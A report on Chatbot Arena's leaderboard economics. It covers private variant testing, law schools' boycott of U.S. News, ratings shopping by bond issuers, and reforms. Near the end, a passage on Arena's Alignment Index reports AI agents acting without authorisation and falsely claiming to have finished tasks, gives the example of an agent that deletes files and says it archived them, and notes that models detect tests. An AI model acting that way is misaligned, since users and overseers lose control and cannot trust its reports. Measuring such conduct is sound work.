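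The main counterexample is Anthropic, which had no models among the private variants in the audit. Goedecke writes that many people considered its Claude Sonnet models the best available for most of 2024, although they struggled on Arena. This was his impression and not a survey, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's popularity on OpenRouter the following spring supports it. By December 2025 Anthropic had moved slightly ahead of OpenAI among corporate customers, according to the article that Low reprints. Chen singled out Anthropic for having principles about what it does and doesn't optimise.

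Anthropic's success suggests that a developer can prosper without heavy private testing, but the auditors may have missed some of its tests, and it may have changed its approach before its models took the top places in 2026. Anthropic never left the leaderboard, so its success isn't evidence that a company can prosper without a rank.

### Complaining without leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a disappointing organisation, leaving it (exit) and staying to try to change it (voice). A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave, but if the people who care most about quality leave first, no effective critics remain.

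Cohere stayed and complained, and its staff questioned Arena about how few battles their model was getting. A month later, in December 2024, Arena published a policy that promised to show models at consistent rates. In a passage that Willison quotes, the auditors said they believed their questions had partly prompted the policy. Arena replied to the audit in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, where it thanked the auditors for their feedback and said their discussions would lead to improvements.

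*Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025 and, from 1 July, the release of all the votes behind the leaderboard, with the names of the models. The rules still include the list but no longer include the promise about votes. By April 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena committed only to releasing "a fraction of the data" it collected. It also said it showed public models at a "typically uniform" rate, with adjustments that included showing new and leading models more often.

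Cohere therefore gained something without giving up its place, but Arena could withdraw what it had granted. Cohere was also a small part of the site. Arena would find a complaint from Google or OpenAI harder to ignore, since it depends on their models to attract visitors. Goedecke points out that the site needs close relationships with the labs to get early access to new models. The developers with the most powerful voice are therefore the ones whose departure would hurt Arena most, but they also have the least to complain about as long as their models get more battles and more data than anyone else's.

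If a small developer that cares about accuracy left Arena, its departure would barely affect the leaderboard, and it would leave the arguments about the rules to companies that like those rules more than it does. It can partly make up for its lack of influence by joining others or by publishing evidence, as Cohere did with researchers from several universities.

### Who could afford to go

Only developers of popular open-weight models literally cannot leave the leaderboard, because they have no way to take their models off the site. They can stop testing privately and advertising their scores, but their models will stay listed, so they don't need to worry about how readers would interpret their absence.

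"Cannot" is too strong for a company that sells mainly to businesses and already has a good reputation. Its customers can test its models themselves or consult other rankings. It may also be absent for an innocent reason, since a developer that sells a specialised model only under private contracts isn't eligible for Arena and so has no score there. If the company has to make its model worse for customers to please voters, leaving could easily be the better choice.

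A developer whose models rank very low may also gain from leaving, because readers know that a model in 150th place is weak but think an absent one might be average. The more developers are absent for reasons unrelated to performance, the safer it is to leave.

The argument is much stronger for a company with a new consumer chatbot and no reputation. It needs attention in the first weeks after launch, and its potential customers tend to look at only one list. Arena can put the company's name beside Google's for little money. If the company stayed away, readers wouldn't necessarily think badly of it, but most would never hear of it.

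It is harder to tell whether leaving would hurt a large consumer company. If OpenAI withdrew, ChatGPT would still have hundreds of millions of users, so the company would remain visible. But its rivals would advertise first place without having to beat it, and reporters would ask whether it had left because Google was winning. Altman's memo suggests that he would find that very unpleasant. No company of OpenAI's size is known to have left, so it is unclear whether the harm would go beyond a few bad headlines.

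## What happened when universities left their rankings

American universities offer a better test of the argument than AI companies do, because some of them have withdrawn from a dominant ranking. In November 2022, the country's most famous law schools began to leave the U.S. News & World Report ranking. Reed College, a small college in Oregon, had stopped cooperating with U.S. News in 1995.

U.S. News has ranked law schools since the late 1980s. *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* (Frye and Ryan, 2025) lists more than a dozen competing rankings, but says that people who mention a law school's rank always mean its U.S. News rank.

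### How law schools adapted to the ranking

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, professors and admissions staff for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). Reactivity is their word for how people change what they do when it is measured. They found that law schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, which counted in the U.S. News formula. Schools also sent glossy brochures to professors elsewhere, who voted on reputation. Some put weaker applicants into part-time courses, because the formula then counted only the scores of full-time students. Others gave their own graduates temporary jobs so that they would count as employed.

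The part-time courses resemble Meta's experimental version of Maverick, since both improved a score without improving what most students or users got. Interviews can't show how many places schools gained in the rankings from such tricks, and deans may have blamed the magazine for their own unpopular decisions. But very different schools had made similar changes.

Espeland and Sauder also describe how a ranking can be self-fulfilling. A school that slips a few places for no good reason attracts slightly weaker applicants, and their test scores then lower its next rank. Their paper *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009) explains why deans who thought the ranking worthless couldn't ignore it. Applicants, employers, former students and university presidents all reacted to a change in rank, so the deans had to react too.

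### Ten of the top 15 in a week

Yale Law School had ranked first every year since the annual U.S. News ranking began. On 16 November 2022 its dean, Heather Gerken, announced that the school would stop taking part. In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report Rankings*, Gerken (2022) objected that U.S. News in effect counted graduates on Yale's own public-interest fellowships as unemployed and ignored programmes that forgive the loans of graduates in low-paid jobs. Test scores and grades made up 20% of a school's rank, which pushed schools to spend scholarship money on high scorers instead of students in need. She found it understandable that "many schools feel compelled to adhere to a commercial magazine's preferences".

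Harvard left the same day, but only after Yale did. Its dean wrote that the school had been deliberating for several months, according to TaxProf Blog's *Harvard Joins Yale In No Longer Participating In The U.S. News* (2022), so it wasn't simply copying Yale.

The table follows the dated headlines in TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard*.

| By | Schools that had newly withdrawn | Total |
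|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2022 | Yale, Harvard | 2 |
| 17 November | Berkeley | 3 |
| 19 November | Stanford, Columbia, Georgetown | 6 |
| 22 November | Michigan, Duke, Northwestern, UCLA | 10 |
| 10 December | Irvine, Davis, Penn, Washington, NYU, Virginia | 16 |
| 10 February 2023 | 26 others | 42 |

Russell Korobkin, the interim dean of UCLA's law school, had told the New York Times that boycotting the rankings had a downside. Within days the school had joined the boycott, as ABA Journal's *Which law schools are now boycotting US News rankings* reported. One would expect this in a coordination game, where leaving becomes safer as others leave.

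Irvine, ranked 37th, was the first school outside the leading group to withdraw. Chicago, ranked third, kept participating. Its dean said most of the data it supplied was already public and it had no reason to withhold the rest, according to 2Civility's *Top Law Schools Opt Out of U.S. News & World Report Rankings*.

When U.S. News published its next ranking in May 2023, 62 of the 196 schools had withheld their data. Cornell withheld its data after declining to join the boycott, and Fordham submitted its data after announcing that it was leaving. The boycott had also spread to medical schools in January 2023, when Harvard's said it would stop sending data.

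### Ranked without their consent

For at least one dean, leaving the rankings was a form of protest. Bloomberg Government's *Law School Boycott of U.S. News Ranking Is a Big Nothing Burger* reports that Berkeley's dean, Erwin Chemerinsky, hoped enough withdrawals would force U.S. News to change its criteria.

U.S. News changed its criteria and kept the schools in the ranking. In a letter of 2 January 2023, reproduced by TaxProf Blog, it said it had spoken to more than 100 deans and representatives of law schools. It said it would rank every school using data that the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, requires them to publish. Schools that answered its survey would get more detailed profile pages. Later that month, it dropped further measures that relied on private data.

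| Part of the formula | Before the boycott | By 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and results in the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers | 21% | 58% |
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Test scores, grades and other admissions figures | about 20% | 10% |
| Spending per student | 10% | none |
| Student debt | 5% | none |

Yale got much of what it had asked for. U.S. News gave full credit for long-term fellowships and for graduates taking further degrees, and halved the weight of admissions figures, but it put off the questions of loan forgiveness and need-based aid. Gerken still refused to return. She said that seeing how U.S. News made its decisions had "only cemented our decision to stop participating", as quoted in Yale Daily News' *U.S. News rankings to be modified, Yale Law doubles down on withdrawal*.

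U.S. News probably had to make some of the changes. The Wall Street Journal pointed out that U.S. News could get spending figures only from the schools, so it could hardly keep using them after the best-known schools stopped reporting. But the admissions consultancy Spivey Consulting, in *Implications of Yale Law Withdrawing from the U.S. News Rankings*, estimated that only 10% to 14% of the rankings data was unavailable elsewhere.

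The boycott also took away most of the schools' leverage. They had influence because U.S. News wanted data that only they could supply. Once it had rebuilt the formula around public data, a school had little to gain by threatening to withhold its figures.

### What happened to the schools

The schools that withdrew stayed near the top. The table shows their ranks in the last ranking before the boycott and in the four since, with Chicago for comparison.

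| School | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stanford | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harvard | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Columbia | 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Virginia | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Berkeley | 9 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| Duke | 11 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Chicago (stayed) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Thirteen of the top 15 schools had announced their withdrawal by mid-December 2022. Their average rank was 8.0 before the boycott and 8.1 in April 2026. Seven had risen, five had fallen, and NYU had returned to its pre-boycott rank.

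Across all schools, the results look slightly worse for those that withheld data. In 2023 they fell by 1.5 places on average, while the others rose by 2.0, according to figures from the consultant Mike Spivey that TaxProf Blog reprinted. Spivey warned that these averages don't show what caused the moves. A new formula had affected every school's rank, and the four biggest falls were all at schools that had submitted data.

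U.S. News did take one step that could have hurt the boycotters directly, throwing out the reputation votes cast by schools that withheld their data. Those schools' own reputation scores then fell by an average of 0.043 on a five-point scale, compared with less than 0.01 for the rest. Yale's dropped from 4.6 to 4.4. Derek Muller, a law professor who studies the rankings, suggested that the boycotting schools employed many graduates of Yale and Harvard, whose friendly votes no longer counted. He also thought that voters might have been punishing Yale for the boycott or for disputes on its campus. But Yale and Harvard were both at 4.7 in TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings And Overall Rankings* (2026).

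Yale Law School lost first place to Stanford in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026) attributes this at least partly to jobs. Of Stanford's 2024 graduates, 98.4% were in long-term, full-time work or further study, compared with 96.2% of Yale's. U.S. News would have had those figures whether or not Yale cooperated. But the 2.2-point gap mattered more because jobs and bar results now made up 58% of the formula, partly because of the boycott Yale had started.

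Yale Law School continued to attract applicants after it left the rankings. Yale University's *Standard 509 Information Report* (2022) lists 4,129 applications for the class that entered in 2022, the last before the school left. LSD.Law's *Yale Law School*, which republishes official figures, lists 4,412 for the following year and 5,562 for the class of 2025, a 26% increase between those two years. Over the same period, the number of law school applicants nationally rose by about 5% and then by 18.3%, or 24% in all, so Yale roughly kept pace.

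Harvard Law School's applications fell from 8,393 in 2022–23 to 7,235 in 2023–24, then rose to 8,917 in 2024–25, only 6% above the 2022–23 figure, according to its *J.D. Admissions Announcements*. Leaving the ranking is a poor explanation for the drop, since Yale left on the same day. Harvard University was also facing a public controversy that year, and its president resigned in January 2024. The law school's application numbers had already been swinging by thousands before the boycott.

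We can learn little from these figures about what happens to a school that disappears from a ranking, because none of these schools did. They stopped helping U.S. News but kept the publicity of being listed. An applicant who opened the list in 2023 still found Yale in first place.

### Who went back

Some law schools have resumed giving US News their data since 2023. More than 50 withheld it in 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Shake-up in US News' 2024 law school rankings*. By 2026, 157 of 198 schools answered the survey and 41 did not (ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings*).

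The law schools that returned seem to have been mostly those ranked below the top. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) suggests that Vanderbilt, Wisconsin, Brooklyn and Syracuse had resumed reporting by 2025, while the 13 leading schools were still boycotting. Brooklyn, then ranked 117th, had more use for a fuller profile page than schools that everyone has heard of, which gain little from one.

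Schools still take part in a ranking that many of their staff don't respect. In a 2026 survey of admissions officers by Kaplan, a test preparation company, 58% said the ranking had lost prestige in the last couple of years. Above the Law's *U.S. News Rankings Lose Prestige, Retain Iron Grip On Legal Academia's Soul* (2026) reported that one officer said opting out could hurt the school's highly ranked specialty programme.

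They may be overestimating the danger. Frye and Ryan tested whether a school that rose in the ranking attracted better students the following year. Using data from 2014 to 2023, they compared each school's change in rank with the next year's change in an index of its new students' test scores and grades. The eight correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Frye and Ryan concluded that applicants had stopped caring about the ranking.

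That goes further than their data allow. They measured the effect of small yearly changes in rank. An applicant might ignore a move from 40th to 43rd but still prefer a school ranked tenth. Their earlier work had found that students' choices broadly matched the U.S. News order. A dean whose school had fallen might also have offered larger scholarships to maintain the quality of the next class, which would hide the damage. The study does weaken the idea that every change in rank matters. If AI customers behave the same way, a developer has little to fear from slipping three places on Arena but could still lose a great deal by disappearing from it.

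### The college that left alone

Reed College's president, Steve Koblik, pulled the college out of the U.S. News rankings in 1995 because he considered the data dubious and the rules arbitrary. U.S. News kept ranking it. In 2019, three Reed students tried to reproduce the published formula and calculated that Reed should have ranked 38th among liberal arts colleges, but U.S. News had ranked it 90th. Lydgate (2019), in *Students Find Glaring Discrepancy in US News Rankings*, called the 52-place difference a penalty for refusing to fill out the magazine's form.

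Reed published this finding about itself, and the students had to estimate some of the information U.S. News would have used. The result may also be specific to Reed. Colleges that withhold data do not seem to rank too low in general, although Reed did in both 2009 and 2019.

Even so, Reed fared very differently from the law schools. Korobkin gave the Wall Street Journal one reason in January 2023, saying that a ranking would lose credibility if it suddenly moved the leading schools down to 50th place. Readers would have noticed if Yale had come 50th, but few have a firm idea of where Reed belongs, so U.S. News could place it 90th without embarrassment. The law schools also had protection that Reed lacked, because U.S. News could use the bar association's figures to rank them. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of leaving in a group from the benefits of fame and public data.

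In 2019, 24 years after it left, Reed was still refusing to take part. A college can evidently survive a bad rank for a long time, though it's unclear how many applicants Reed lost.

### How far this applies to Arena

The law schools withheld information that only they could provide, but they stayed in the rankings. This is more like a developer ending its private tests on Arena than removing its models. The schools' experience suggests that a famous developer could give up private testing without much harm to its reputation, especially if others soon did the same, and that an obscure developer would find this harder to sustain.

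Some AI companies could remove themselves from a ranking more easily than Yale could. U.S. News can rank a law school from public records, but Arena needs access to a running model, so OpenAI or Anthropic could try to block that access and disappear from the leaderboard. This makes their threat to leave stronger than the law schools' was, but they would also risk being absent from the ranking, which the law schools never did. Developers of open-weight models are in much the same position as the schools, because Arena can run their models without their help.

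Reputation also lasts longer for law schools than for AI developers. Yale's score in the reputation survey was 4.8 or 4.9 in every year from 1998 to 2021, so applicants in 2022 hardly needed a ranking to know it was good. An AI model can lose the lead within weeks, and a developer's past successes are weaker evidence about its newest model. But the faster pace also makes leaving easier to reverse, because a developer could return with its next model a few months later, while a law school has to wait for the next annual ranking.

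Law schools gave up very little when they stopped filling in the U.S. News form. They had been supplying the data at their own expense and got a profile page in return. A developer that left Arena would lose training data while its rivals kept collecting it.

The law schools also had the advantage that Yale left first. Yale had topped the ranking year after year, so nobody could accuse it of leaving over a poor result, and nine of its closest competitors followed within a week. The equivalent on Arena would be for Google to leave while it held the top three places.

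## A referee paid by the developers it ranks

Arena makes money by selling evaluations, and some of the buyers are developers it ranks. If Google left, Arena might lose a customer as well as its three top-ranked models. Large developers can therefore influence Arena with their spending in a way that small ones can't, and Arena has a reason to want all of them to keep testing.

### From donations to $3.1 billion

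Arena had nothing to sell until September 2025. It began on donations and grants, including some from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Google's data science platform Kaggle and the computing company Together, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's co-founder and current chief executive, said in Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026) that Anjney Midha, then a partner at a16z, set up a legal entity for the project and became its first chief executive. He said Midha told the students they could walk away if they didn't want to start a business. According to Angelopoulos, the founders had considered staying at the university or becoming a nonprofit, but thought neither would bring in enough money.

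When Arena announced the company in April 2025, it admitted that it hadn't fully worked out how to make money, but it knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations to speed up their work.

| Date | Event | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million seed round | $600 million | No paid product yet |
| September 2025 | Launch of paid evaluations | | |
| January 2026 | $150 million Series A round | $1.7 billion | Over $30 million |
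| June 2026 | Revenue announcement | | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million Series B round | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

The first valuation comes from a Bloomberg report cited by Verdict, and the January figures come from SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Angelopoulos announced the June milestone himself in *$100M in eight months*.

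Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's income multiplied by 12, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. Constantin reported that Angelopoulos acknowledged customers pay for what they use and don't have recurring subscriptions. A large customer could therefore spend much less the following month.

Arena also pays developers for the answers that visitors get for free, and Angelopoulos said it receives the same discounts as any other large business customer. A company like Google can therefore be Arena's supplier and customer while competing for first place on its leaderboard.

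### What the customers get

In the launch post for its paid product, AI Evaluations, Arena offered customers detailed analysis of their models' strengths and weaknesses, based on votes by Arena's visitors. It also offered representative samples of the feedback, so that customers could check the analysis, and a guaranteed delivery time. A developer whose model is in eighth place on the public leaderboard could learn from the analysis that the model loses mostly on long coding questions, and get examples to study.

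Arena sells this to AI developers and other businesses that use AI, but it named no customers in the launch post or the June announcement. Sacra infers that a few leading AI developers and large companies probably account for much of the revenue. Arena promised flexible pricing for nonprofit institutions and developers of open-weight models.

Visitors can still chat, vote and read the leaderboard for free, and developers don't have to pay for a public model to appear on it. Who pays for private testing is less clear. The April 2026 policy on such tests mentions no fee. But Arena included models "awaiting release" in its promise of equal treatment for paid evaluations, which suggests that customers can pay to have unreleased models tested too. Outsiders can't tell how much of Arena's income comes from private tests.

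### Customers, donors and investors

TechCrunch wrote in its notes for a podcast with Arena's founders that the companies Arena ranks "are also their backers". It also mentioned Arena taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A backer could be an investor, a donor or a customer, and the difference matters because an investor owns part of the company and profits when its value rises.

No leading developer appears among the investors Arena has named. According to *LMArena and The Future of AI Reliability*, a16z and the University of California's investment office led the seed round, and the other named participants were also investment firms. The list ended with "and others", so it doesn't rule out a developer with a small stake. The announced investors in the January round were also investment firms. In October, the new investors included the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell, according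 to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*. Salesforce has released its own AI models, but none was in the top ten on Arena's text leaderboard in late November.

Google was a donor, through Kaggle. LMSYS, the nonprofit that grew out of Arena's original research group, lists among its supporters Google Cloud and NVIDIA, a chip maker that also releases AI models. But that list covers all of LMSYS's projects, and Arena has since left the group, so it doesn't show that either company's donation went to Arena.

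OpenAI and Anthropic therefore seem to be customers, not owners. Google seems to be a customer that also once donated. This makes TechCrunch's word "backers" misleading, although the developers' payments can still create a conflict of interest.

Some of Arena's investors have stakes in the developers it ranks. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round. Lightspeed had led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in the French developer Mistral and in xAI. These firms could profit if a company they partly own ranked higher, but would lose money if readers stopped trusting Arena. Nothing public suggests that any of them has tried to influence a score.

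### The conflict and Arena's defence

Arena publishes a ranking that people treat as independent, but it earns money from companies that want to rank well. If a large customer was unhappy with its rank and stopped buying evaluations, Arena would lose income. This is a conflict of interest even if nobody at Arena acts on it.

Angelopoulos answered this concern on Latent Space. He said Arena lists released models regardless of whether their developers pay or how well the models score, and that no developer can pay to have a model removed. He described the score as a count of what millions of people had voted for. He also called the public leaderboard both "a charity" and "a loss leader", but a loss leader is meant to increase sales of other products. Developers buy analysis of Arena's voters partly because those voters decide a public ranking, so the free leaderboard helps sell the paid product.

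The strongest part of the defence is that Arena publishes its ranking code and has logged changes to its method since July 2025. Arena says this lets anyone audit the leaderboard using the data it releases. But it releases only some of the votes, so outsiders can check that the method works as described but can't reproduce the current table.

Arena could favour a customer without inventing votes, because it decides which votes to discard as suspicious and how to correct for style. The style correction alone can move a model several places, as it did with Maverick. The same rules apply to every model, but staff could know which customer a rule change would help.

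Arena would be taking a large risk if it falsified scores for a customer. Suppose the favour was worth $20 million, and exposure would destroy the company's entire $3.1 billion value. The favour would pay only if the chance of exposure was below about 0.6%. This gives Arena a good reason not to do it, although individual employees may care more about this year's sales than about the company's value in ten years.

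### Advantages that don't require a false vote

A developer that pays Arena for analysis can gain an advantage even if Arena counts every vote correctly. The developer may learn sooner than its rivals why voters dislike a model, fix the problem and release a better one. The new score would be accurate, but a rival that couldn't afford the analysis would have competed with less information.

Testing capacity could create another advantage. Each private variant needs at least 1,000 votes, and Arena has a limited number of visitors. If it guarantees one developer results by a certain date and doesn't have enough votes for everyone, another developer has to wait. Arena hasn't published waiting times, so outsiders can't tell whether this happens. Arena reserves some battles for public models, but that rule doesn't determine how it divides the rest among companies testing in private.

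Charging by use also gives Arena a reason to encourage testing. If private tests are part of what it sells, a developer that tests 27 variants would pay more than one that tests a single variant. Arena would earn more from the repeated testing that lets developers publish a lucky score, whichever developer won.

There is no public evidence that payment has changed any model's score or that paying customers get more private tests than other developers. The audit by Singh and colleagues found large differences in private testing, but its data end in April 2025, before Arena had a paid product. Arena counted more than 300 pre-release tests by the end of that month. The inequality therefore began before these payments and could continue without them. Nobody outside Arena can check whether payments have made it worse without knowing who the customers are and how many tests each has run.

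A developer can stop buying evaluations and stay on the leaderboard, because Arena promises to rank its public models anyway, but it loses information that its rivals can still buy. The price is unlikely to matter much to Google or OpenAI, since Arena's annual revenue is small compared with what they spend on building models. A small developer may find the price harder to justify. It also gains little by threatening to cancel, whereas a company that accounted for a tenth of Arena's revenue could threaten to withdraw about $10 million a year.

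### When the seller of a bond pays for its rating

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these grades, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies and banks that sell the bonds.

Rating agencies began charging bond issuers at different times, which created a natural experiment. Moody's was already charging them when Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. Before the switch, S&P's grades were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose to the same level, but only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, such as those that would bring in larger fees.

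A researcher could try something similar with Arena. If Arena named its customers, the researcher could compare their scores before and after September 2025 with their scores on another ranking based on human votes. A rise only on Arena would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove bias, because customers might have used the analysis to please Arena's voters.

Ratings can be too high even when every agency is honest. Before the financial crisis of 2008, a bank selling a package of mortgages could ask several agencies for preliminary ratings, then hire the one that offered the highest rating, a practice called ratings shopping. Investors never saw the other ratings.

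Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp analysed ratings shopping in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, each agency's estimate is correct on average but contains some error. If an issuer gets three estimates and publishes the highest, the published estimate will be too high by about 0.85 standard errors on average, assuming the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Issuers gain little from shopping when a bond is simple, because the agencies mostly agree, but they gain more when a security is complicated and the agencies disagree more. Investors who take the published rating at face value then pay too much.

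This is the same selection bias as in private testing on Arena, where a small number of votes has the same effect as disagreement between agencies. But the bank gets several opinions of one security, whereas a developer usually tests different variants, so part of the developer's gain can be real.

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro considered agencies that might also exaggerate on purpose. In their model, an agency earns its fee only if the issuer accepts the rating. Exaggerating wins the fee but puts future business at risk if investors find out. Agencies are more tempted to exaggerate in a boom, because few bonds fail and so few bad ratings are exposed, and when many investors take ratings at face value. Competition can make matters worse, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's opinion can go to another.

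| | Mortgage securities before 2008 | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the rating | The agency's analysts | Voters, using Arena's rules |
| When the agency or site earns its fee | If the issuer chooses its rating | As customers use the service |
| How a company shops | Asks several agencies | Tests several variants |
| What readers don't see | The rejected ratings | The scores of unreleased variants |

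Arena seems to have less reason to exaggerate than the agencies did, because its fee doesn't appear to depend on whether the customer likes the result. But Bolton and colleagues' argument that a single agency prevents shopping doesn't apply here, because a developer can shop within Arena itself.

Researchers disagree about how much of the failure in 2008 came from shopping. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found, in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, which is what shopping would produce. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), by John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang, found that among the AAA-rated parts of collateralised debt obligations (securities built from other debts), those rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. The paper also found that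 agencies had raised ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor was more lenient. That is a more serious failing than shopping, and nobody has shown anything like it at Arena.

### What changed after 2008

In June 2008 the three largest rating agencies reached an agreement with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo. They would charge banks for reviewing mortgage securities even if the banks didn't hire them for the final rating, and they would disclose which deals they had reviewed. The fee no longer depended on offering the highest rating, but a bank could still collect several opinions and publish the best. Bolton and colleagues concluded that such a reform would work much better if agencies also had to publish every rating they produced. The agreement had little immediate effect because the crisis had nearly ended sales of new mortgage securities of this kind.

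The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to address ratings shopping directly in October 2009. It proposed that issuers using a rating to sell registered securities also disclose any preliminary ratings from other agencies and any final ratings they had obtained but not used. The equivalent on Arena would be publishing the scores of a developer's rejected variants next to the winner's.

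The SEC never adopted the proposal. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, removed an exemption that had protected agencies from one form of legal liability for ratings in official sales documents. In response, the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. Sales of some registered securities stalled, and SEC staff allowed issuers of asset-backed securities to leave ratings out. This made a rule requiring more ratings in the same documents much harder to put into practice. The rule would also have missed many of the riskiest securities, which banks sold privately.

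The European Union went further with its 2009 regulation, which requires rating agencies to disclose information about every complex security an issuer submits to them for a preliminary rating, even if the issuer doesn't hire them. Investors can then see that an agency reviewed a security and wasn't hired, though not necessarily what rating it would have given.

Other American reforms changed less than their supporters had hoped. One SEC rule made banks share their data with agencies they hadn't hired, so that those agencies could publish competing ratings, but few did. Congress also told the SEC to study having a board assign agencies to securities, so that issuers could no longer choose them. The SEC never set up the board, and issuers still pay the largest agencies. In 2014 the SEC barred agencies' sales staff from taking part in ratings. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*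 (2015), Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found no evidence that the act had made corporate bond ratings more accurate. They reported that agencies had become more cautious, issuing lower ratings and more false warnings.

### Judging safety as well as popularity

On 8 October 2026, the day it announced its latest funding, Arena released its Alignment Index. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the index measures three kinds of misbehaviour by AI agents in real use: doing something the user hasn't authorised, attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished a task when they haven't.

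Arena argued in its funding announcement that fixed tests fail once a model detects it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) quotes the statement and reports the first results, with several OpenAI models near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. If TechCrunch is right that both OpenAI and Anthropic pay Arena, payment alone can't explain that order.

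An outside evaluator that developers pay is still more independent than developers grading themselves. But Arena's main defence, that votes set the scores, is weaker for agents. A visitor knows which of two letters she prefers, but she may be satisfied with an agent that deletes her files and tells her it has archived them. Someone has to compare the agent's claim with what it did and decide what counts as unauthorised, so the result depends more on Arena's own definitions and checks. By July Arena had begun to rank models on factual accuracy and to offer rankings judged by AI models trained on past votes.

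The index could also make leaving more awkward. A developer missing from the chat leaderboard can say it doesn't care for a popularity contest, but that explanation won't work for a safety ranking, where customers may wonder what the developer is hiding. But the index is only two months old, and there is no evidence yet that buyers or regulators rely on it.

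## Rules that would take away the reward for gaming

Arena earns money from developers' tests, but it also writes the rules that determine what developers can gain from them. A developer that wants to compete honestly, with one version of each model, needs rules under which its rivals gain nothing by testing 27 versions. It could then enter just one without losing rank, even if it didn't trust its rivals to do the same.

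Singh and colleagues ended their audit with five proposals, and Arena has rewritten its policy several times since. Hays and colleagues designed a new way to calculate the ranking.

### Five proposals from the audit

The most far-reaching proposal would stop developers from withdrawing a score. Arena would permanently publish the result of every variant, including the code-named ones. Developers would also have to disclose how many variants they had tested before a launch. A company could still test 27 variants, but readers would see all 27 scores and could judge how lucky the best one was.

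Developers would lose a place to experiment. A company might want to know whether voters would accept a model that gives shorter answers or flatters them less. It would be less willing to test this if a poor result stayed on the public record and rivals could see what it was working on. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, since it lets visitors try models in development and keeps the developer's name secret until release. Arena could preserve much of this by waiting to publish the scores until the developer releases the model.

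Some developers would probably test their models with paid evaluators instead, and outsiders would see none of that testing. Even so, luck would influence Arena's ranking less, because a variant that won by luck with paid evaluators would start on Arena with new votes. Arena would lose income and early access to models, and small developers that can't afford to hire evaluators would lose a source of feedback.

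Singh and colleagues also want a public limit on private variants, such as three per developer at a time. With 2,000 votes each, the best of three identical variants scores about seven points too high on average, compared with 16 points for the best of 27. An equally good rival that tested only once would have a one in four chance of finishing ahead of the best of three, compared with one in 28 for the best of 27. But a developer could test three variants, withdraw them and test three more, reaching 27 after nine rounds. Elsewhere in the audit, Singh and colleagues apply the limit to each model launch, which would prevent this.

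The limit would have to cover a whole company, because Arena can't see which model is running on a developer's server. That would be awkward for companies with many products. In July 2026, Arena added three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to its text leaderboard on the same day, so a limit of three would have allowed only one variant of each. But most developers would hardly notice the limit. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports just over 300 private tests alongside more than 400 public models, or fewer than one test per public model on average.

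A third proposal is for Arena to retire the bottom 30% of models in each of three groups (proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source) once the scores have settled. Developers of open models would keep collecting votes and data for longer. Singh and colleagues also wanted to keep enough links between models for the scores to be reliable. They simulated 2,000 battles among seven models of known strength. The ranking was correct when every model could face every other, but the lower four models were in the wrong order when only some pairings were allowed.

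This proposal would require many more votes to keep the ranking as precise. At the time of the audit, only about 38 of the 243 public models still appeared regularly in battles. Retiring 30% of the public models would have left 170. If Arena had spread the same number of new votes evenly over all of them, each model would have received less than a quarter as many, and the margins of error on those votes would have roughly doubled, giving luck more influence on the ranking.

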